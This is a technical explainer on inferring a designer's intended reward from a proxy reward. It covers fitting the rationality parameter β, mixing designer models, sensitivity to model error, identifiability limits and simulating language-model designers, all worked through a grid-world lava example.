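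The method works because reward counts at every step of a trajectory, while the estimate of the future counts only at the end. A state-rating designer's proxy combines the two into a single number for each state. For any beliefs she might have, the robot can usually find a true reward that explains the numbers, so it can't infer her beliefs from the proxy alone. Asking her to compare a few trajectories with the same ending would help, because her answers would depend on what she wants and not on what she expects to happen next.

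## Can the designer model be learned from data?

So far, every designer model has been an assumption, and researchers have chosen β = 1 only for convenience. They could instead give people a goal, ask them to write a reward for it, and see which model best predicts the rewards they write.

### Fitting β to known goals

Suppose researchers give 20 designers the goal SG* and show each of them the training map and the usual menu. Writing S loses a designer one point, and the noisy-optimizer model predicts that a fraction 1/(1 + 2e^β) of them will write it. If three of the 20 write S, the best-fitting β is 1.04. This estimate is rough, since β would be 2.25 if one designer wrote S and 0.41 if five did. The researchers can then test the model on another goal. With β = 1.04, it predicts that about four of 20 designers who want S* will write something else. If 12 do, a single β doesn't describe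 the designers' choices for both goals.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* fitted β in this way for simulated and real people in grid worlds. Each simulated person gave feedback five times on each of four known calibration rewards. The researchers chose the β that made this feedback most probable, then used it to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. They did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, and emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot partway. The paper lists proxy rewards among the kinds of feedback the Boltzmann rule can describe, but does not test them. A β fitted to comparisons would be a poor substitute for one fitted to proxy rewards, because choosing between two routes is much easier than writing a reward.

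In the simulations, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one, and much better than a default of 1 when the person was very noisy. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and the running example shows why. If a designer who wants SG* writes S by mistake, a robot that assumes β = 1 still gives SG* a probability of 14%, but one that assumes β = 5 gives it only 0.3%. If a perfect designer writes SG and the robot assumes β = 0.5, it gives SG* and SGL* 39% each and S* 22%, so the right candidates are still the most probable. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern with demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the best results came from deliberately assuming that the expert was less rational than they were.

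Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases, such as shortsightedness. It didn't help with optimism, where the simulated person overestimated the chance of good outcomes and the best-fitting β varied more across rewards. In a study with seven people, the researchers made demonstrations hard by giving the robot slippery controls. Fitting β improved inferences from these demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

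A fitted β for reward design would probably be too high because, as in the studies of independent design, participants get their goal from researchers and so can't forget part of it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* acknowledges that getting someone to adopt a calibration reward may be difficult in practice. Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it, so it would be sensible to use a lower value than the fitted one.

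β also need not be the same for every choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lets it vary with how reliable each human judgment is likely to be. A robot could do the same with proxies, for instance by using a lower β for one that the designer wrote for an unfamiliar kind of environment.

### Keeping several designer models

A robot that can't tell which designer model is right can use several. If m stands for a model and P(m) for its probability before the robot sees the proxy, then

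P(r* | r) ∝ P(r*) × Σ P(m) × P(r | r*, m)

where the sum runs over the models. This extends the average over anticipated situations, and it likewise assumes that how the designer works is independent of what she wants.

The proxy also changes the probabilities of the models:

P(m | r) ∝ P(m) × Σ P(r*) × P(r | r*, m)

where the sum runs over the candidate true rewards. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to three models of a designer who saw only the training map, and receives SG.

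| Designer model | Likelihood under S* | Under SG* | Under SGL* | Model's probability after SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyist, 90% accurate | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 25% |
| Noisy optimizer, β = 1 | 0.107 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 24% |
| Satisficer who starts from S | 0 | 1 | 1 | 51% |
| Average of the three | 0.052 | 0.774 | 0.491 | |

The posterior is 4% S*, 59% SG* and 37% SGL*, so the robot takes the detour. The probability of the satisficer model rises to 51% because that model never predicts SGL and so gives SG more probability. One proxy is weak evidence for such a large shift, and a robot that received many proxies from a single designer could become certain of one of the three models even if all three were inaccurate and that one was only the closest.

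Even a small probability that the designer was careless can matter. If she saw both maps and wrote SG, the noisy optimizer with β = 1 gives SGL* a probability of 0.1%. Adding a 5% chance that she picked from the menu at random raises this to 2.1%. A robot maximizing expected reward would still drive over the lava, but for the cautious planner from Lavaland, the chance that a sample of 50 rewards includes SGL* rises from 5% to 65%.

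A simple experiment could distinguish the three models. Researchers would tell designers to want SGL* and ask them to write a reward for the lava-free map. The copyist model predicts that designers will include the lava penalty 90% of the time, the noisy optimizer model predicts 42%, and the satisficer model predicts that they never will. No published study appears to have done this. Recent work fits human models to comparisons and demonstrations, but none of it seems to have fitted a model of reward design to either people or language models.

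More detailed models of the decision process need more data. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) sets out a general method for fitting a model of the whole decision process to behavior, with parameters for traits such as optimism and flexibility. Such a method can only find the departures from rationality that the researchers thought to include.

### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

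No fitted model will be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* studied whether a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the reward inferred from demonstrations. In this setting, the robot picks the reward that makes the observed actions most probable.

The paper's first theorem shows that even a tiny error in the human model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any data set, any assumed human model and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible human within that limit for whom the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a human who deviates from the model only at the exact actions in the data set, which a real person is unlikely to do.

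The second theorem rules out such cases with a smoothness condition. Under the true and the assumed human models, the logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when the reward for chocolate goes up. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

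(2/c) × the average divergence between the true and the assumed behavior

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The researchers found a simple navigation task that breaks the condition. But the pattern from their simulations of false beliefs, where small model errors led to small reward errors, also held for simulated people who were shortsighted or still learning the task. They also collected demonstrations from ten people landing a simulated spacecraft and trained a model to imitate them. As the robot's assumed model moved from a near-perfect pilot toward this imitation, its estimate of where the people were trying to land improved.

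This result is useful for the grass penalty in the running example, but not for the lava penalty. When the designer has seen only the training map, the likelihood of SG is the same whatever her true penalty for lava. The likelihood curve is flat, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem also assumes that the data single out one true reward, but here SG* and SGL* are tied. A small error in the estimated reward can also greatly change behavior in a new environment, which is why the paper measures errors in the reward itself.

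### Could the designer want the opposite?

A robot that doesn't know the designer's goal has to infer both the goal and how she pursues it. The Boltzmann rule represents the goal by V and how she pursues it by β, but uses them only as the product β × V, so β depends on the units of the reward.

Methods that learn from comparisons have the same problem. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) first estimates the product of β and the preference parameters for each person, then estimates β separately. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates both together, but its model of rationality needs a known component that isn't zero everywhere. Even then, the likelihood can have several peaks, so a standard search may stop at the wrong one.

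Making the reward larger and β smaller is harmless if the robot only has to find the best route, but changing the sign of both is not. A designer with β = −1 prefers worse outcomes, so if she values speed, she is drawn to SG because it wastes two minutes. On the training map, she writes SG with probability 0.468 under S* and 0.212 under either SG* or SGL*. The posterior is then 52% S*, 24% SG* and 24% SGL*, so S* becomes the most probable and the robot drives over the lava.

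If the robot gives even odds to β = 1 and β = −1, the posterior is 31% S*, 34% SG* and 34% SGL*, almost the same as the prior. The robot also learns little from SG about which kind of designer it has, since the probability of β = 1 rises only from 50% to 52%.

The problem gets worse if the candidates include the negative of each reward, such as one that gives +1 per minute and +3 per grass crossing. A designer with β = −1 who wants the negative of SG* behaves exactly like a designer with β = 1 who wants SG*. With equal priors, every reward stays exactly as probable as its negative, no matter how many proxies she writes or how many maps she writes them for. The expected value of every route is then zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer one over another.

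Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They call the process that turns a person's reward into behavior a planner, and assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, for any reward function, some planner turns it into that behavior. The simplest proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behavior. Their formula for the likelihood is the mixture formula with planners in place of designer models, and they point out that it is undefined without prior probabilities for the planners.

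Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favoring simple explanations, the obvious remedy, makes the problem worse. Three bad explanations are always available. For a written reward, they are that the designer writes SG whatever she wants, that she wants exactly what she wrote, and that she wants the opposite of what she wrote because she always writes the opposite of what she wants. Each predicts SG with certainty, while the noisy optimizer with β = 1 gives it a probability of at most 42%. Each is also short to describe because it needs little beyond the behavior itself, whereas a realistic explanation has to specify which biases people have and how strong they are.

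"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that, in any reasonable programming language, the bad explanations of a person's behavior are among the shortest, and that reversing both the planner and the reward adds little length. It conjectures that realistic explanations are longer, and supports this with informal arguments, such as how much detail it takes to describe even one well-known bias.

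### What outside knowledge can settle

The objection concerns what a robot can infer from behavior alone. People often infer each other's wishes, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it. A robot needs similar assumptions. The running example already contains one, because S*, SG* and SGL* all penalize wasted time.

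That assumption is enough to test the sign of β. In the test, the designer gets a map with two dirt roads, one taking 2 minutes and the other 4, and chooses a reward of −1 or +1 per minute. All three true rewards favor the shorter road. A designer with β = 1 writes −1 per minute 88% of the time, compared with 12% for a designer with β = −1. If the robot starts with even odds and she writes −1, the probability of β = 1 rises to 88%. When she then writes SG for the training map, the posterior is 16% S*, 42% SG* and 42% SGL*. After three such test results, the robot can practically ignore β = −1.

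Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much this kind of knowledge helps. They simulated people with various biases moving through grid worlds and trained a neural network to imitate their planning. In one version, the network first learned from 7,000 cases with known rewards. In another, it had no known rewards to learn from but started out as a near-optimal planner, on the assumption that people are roughly competent. The table shows the share of the maximum true reward that a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated people.

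| What the robot assumed or learned | Share of best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann noise | 80% |
| Learned from cases with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 86% |
| Learned, with no such start | 3% |

The network in the last row predicted the people's actions in new grid worlds better than any of the others. For the optimal person, for example, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. A designer model can therefore predict proxies very well and still be useless for inferring what the designer wants.

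For the optimal person, the learned planners recovered only 87–89% of the possible reward, while an exact planning algorithm recovered 98%. The researchers concluded that robots will need both data and known facts about human biases.

The Hungry-Thirsty study already provides a small data set for fitting a designer model. It contains 30 rewards submitted by experts who knew the true reward. The experts all worked on the same task, though, so their rewards can't be used to test whether the model holds for other goals.

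With enough data, a robot could skip the designer model and learn directly which true rewards go with which proxies. *Supervised Reward Inference* takes this approach to inferring rewards from behavior instead of proxies. It proves that, with unlimited data and a suitable network, the method does as well as Bayesian inference with the correct human model, provided that the new behavior comes from the same distribution as the training data. In one test, the method inferred rewards from a simulated robot arm that reached toward a goal without picking anything up. A robot trained on these rewards moved an object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% when trained on the true reward. The method used 1,280 tasks with known rewards, far more than anyone has collected from reward designers.

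Data like this could even help break the tie between SG* and SGL* by improving the prior. If most designers who penalized grass on earlier projects also turned out to mind lava, the robot should expect the same of the next one. But this works only if the goals are the designers' own. If researchers assigned the goals, the data would only show how often the researchers chose SGL*.

### Simulating a language-model designer

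When the designer is a language model, researchers can run it repeatedly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* repeated each search five or ten times per task and hid the benchmark's own reward from the model. It did not use the results to infer goals, but researchers might be able to use a similar setup to estimate the likelihood by simulation.

For each candidate true reward, researchers would write an instruction that expresses it, run the design system many times and count how often it produces the observed proxy. Two runs will rarely produce identical code, so the researchers would have to count proxies that lead to the same behavior as the observed one in the test environments, or that are close to it by some measure of distance. Statisticians call this approach approximate Bayesian computation.

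Running 100 simulations per candidate would estimate likelihoods of 0.107 and 0.422 with standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.05, which is accurate enough to tell S* from SG*. Rare events are harder to estimate. If the designer saw both maps and wanted SGL*, the noisy-optimizer model gives SG a probability of 0.0009, so 100 runs would most likely never produce it, but the robot shouldn't conclude that SG is impossible. Computation is another limit. Each full search in the benchmark trained about 40 policies, so 100 searches for each of three candidates would train about 12,000. Simulating only the first draft would require no training.

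The distances in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggest that these proxies carry information about the goal. On the robot-arm tasks, the rewards from most methods were about 0.2 away from the benchmark's hand-written reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. To infer the goal from a proxy, researchers would also need to know how close the proxy was to the rewards for other tasks. A proxy that was equally close to the rewards for pushing and for picking up an object would not show which task the user wanted.

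Simulation avoids the identifiability objection for the language model, since researchers don't have to guess how it turns an instruction into a reward. The robot still needs a separate model of the person who wrote the instruction. Researchers would also have to keep the exact version of the language model. The benchmark's creators could not fully reproduce some earlier methods because the original models were no longer available.
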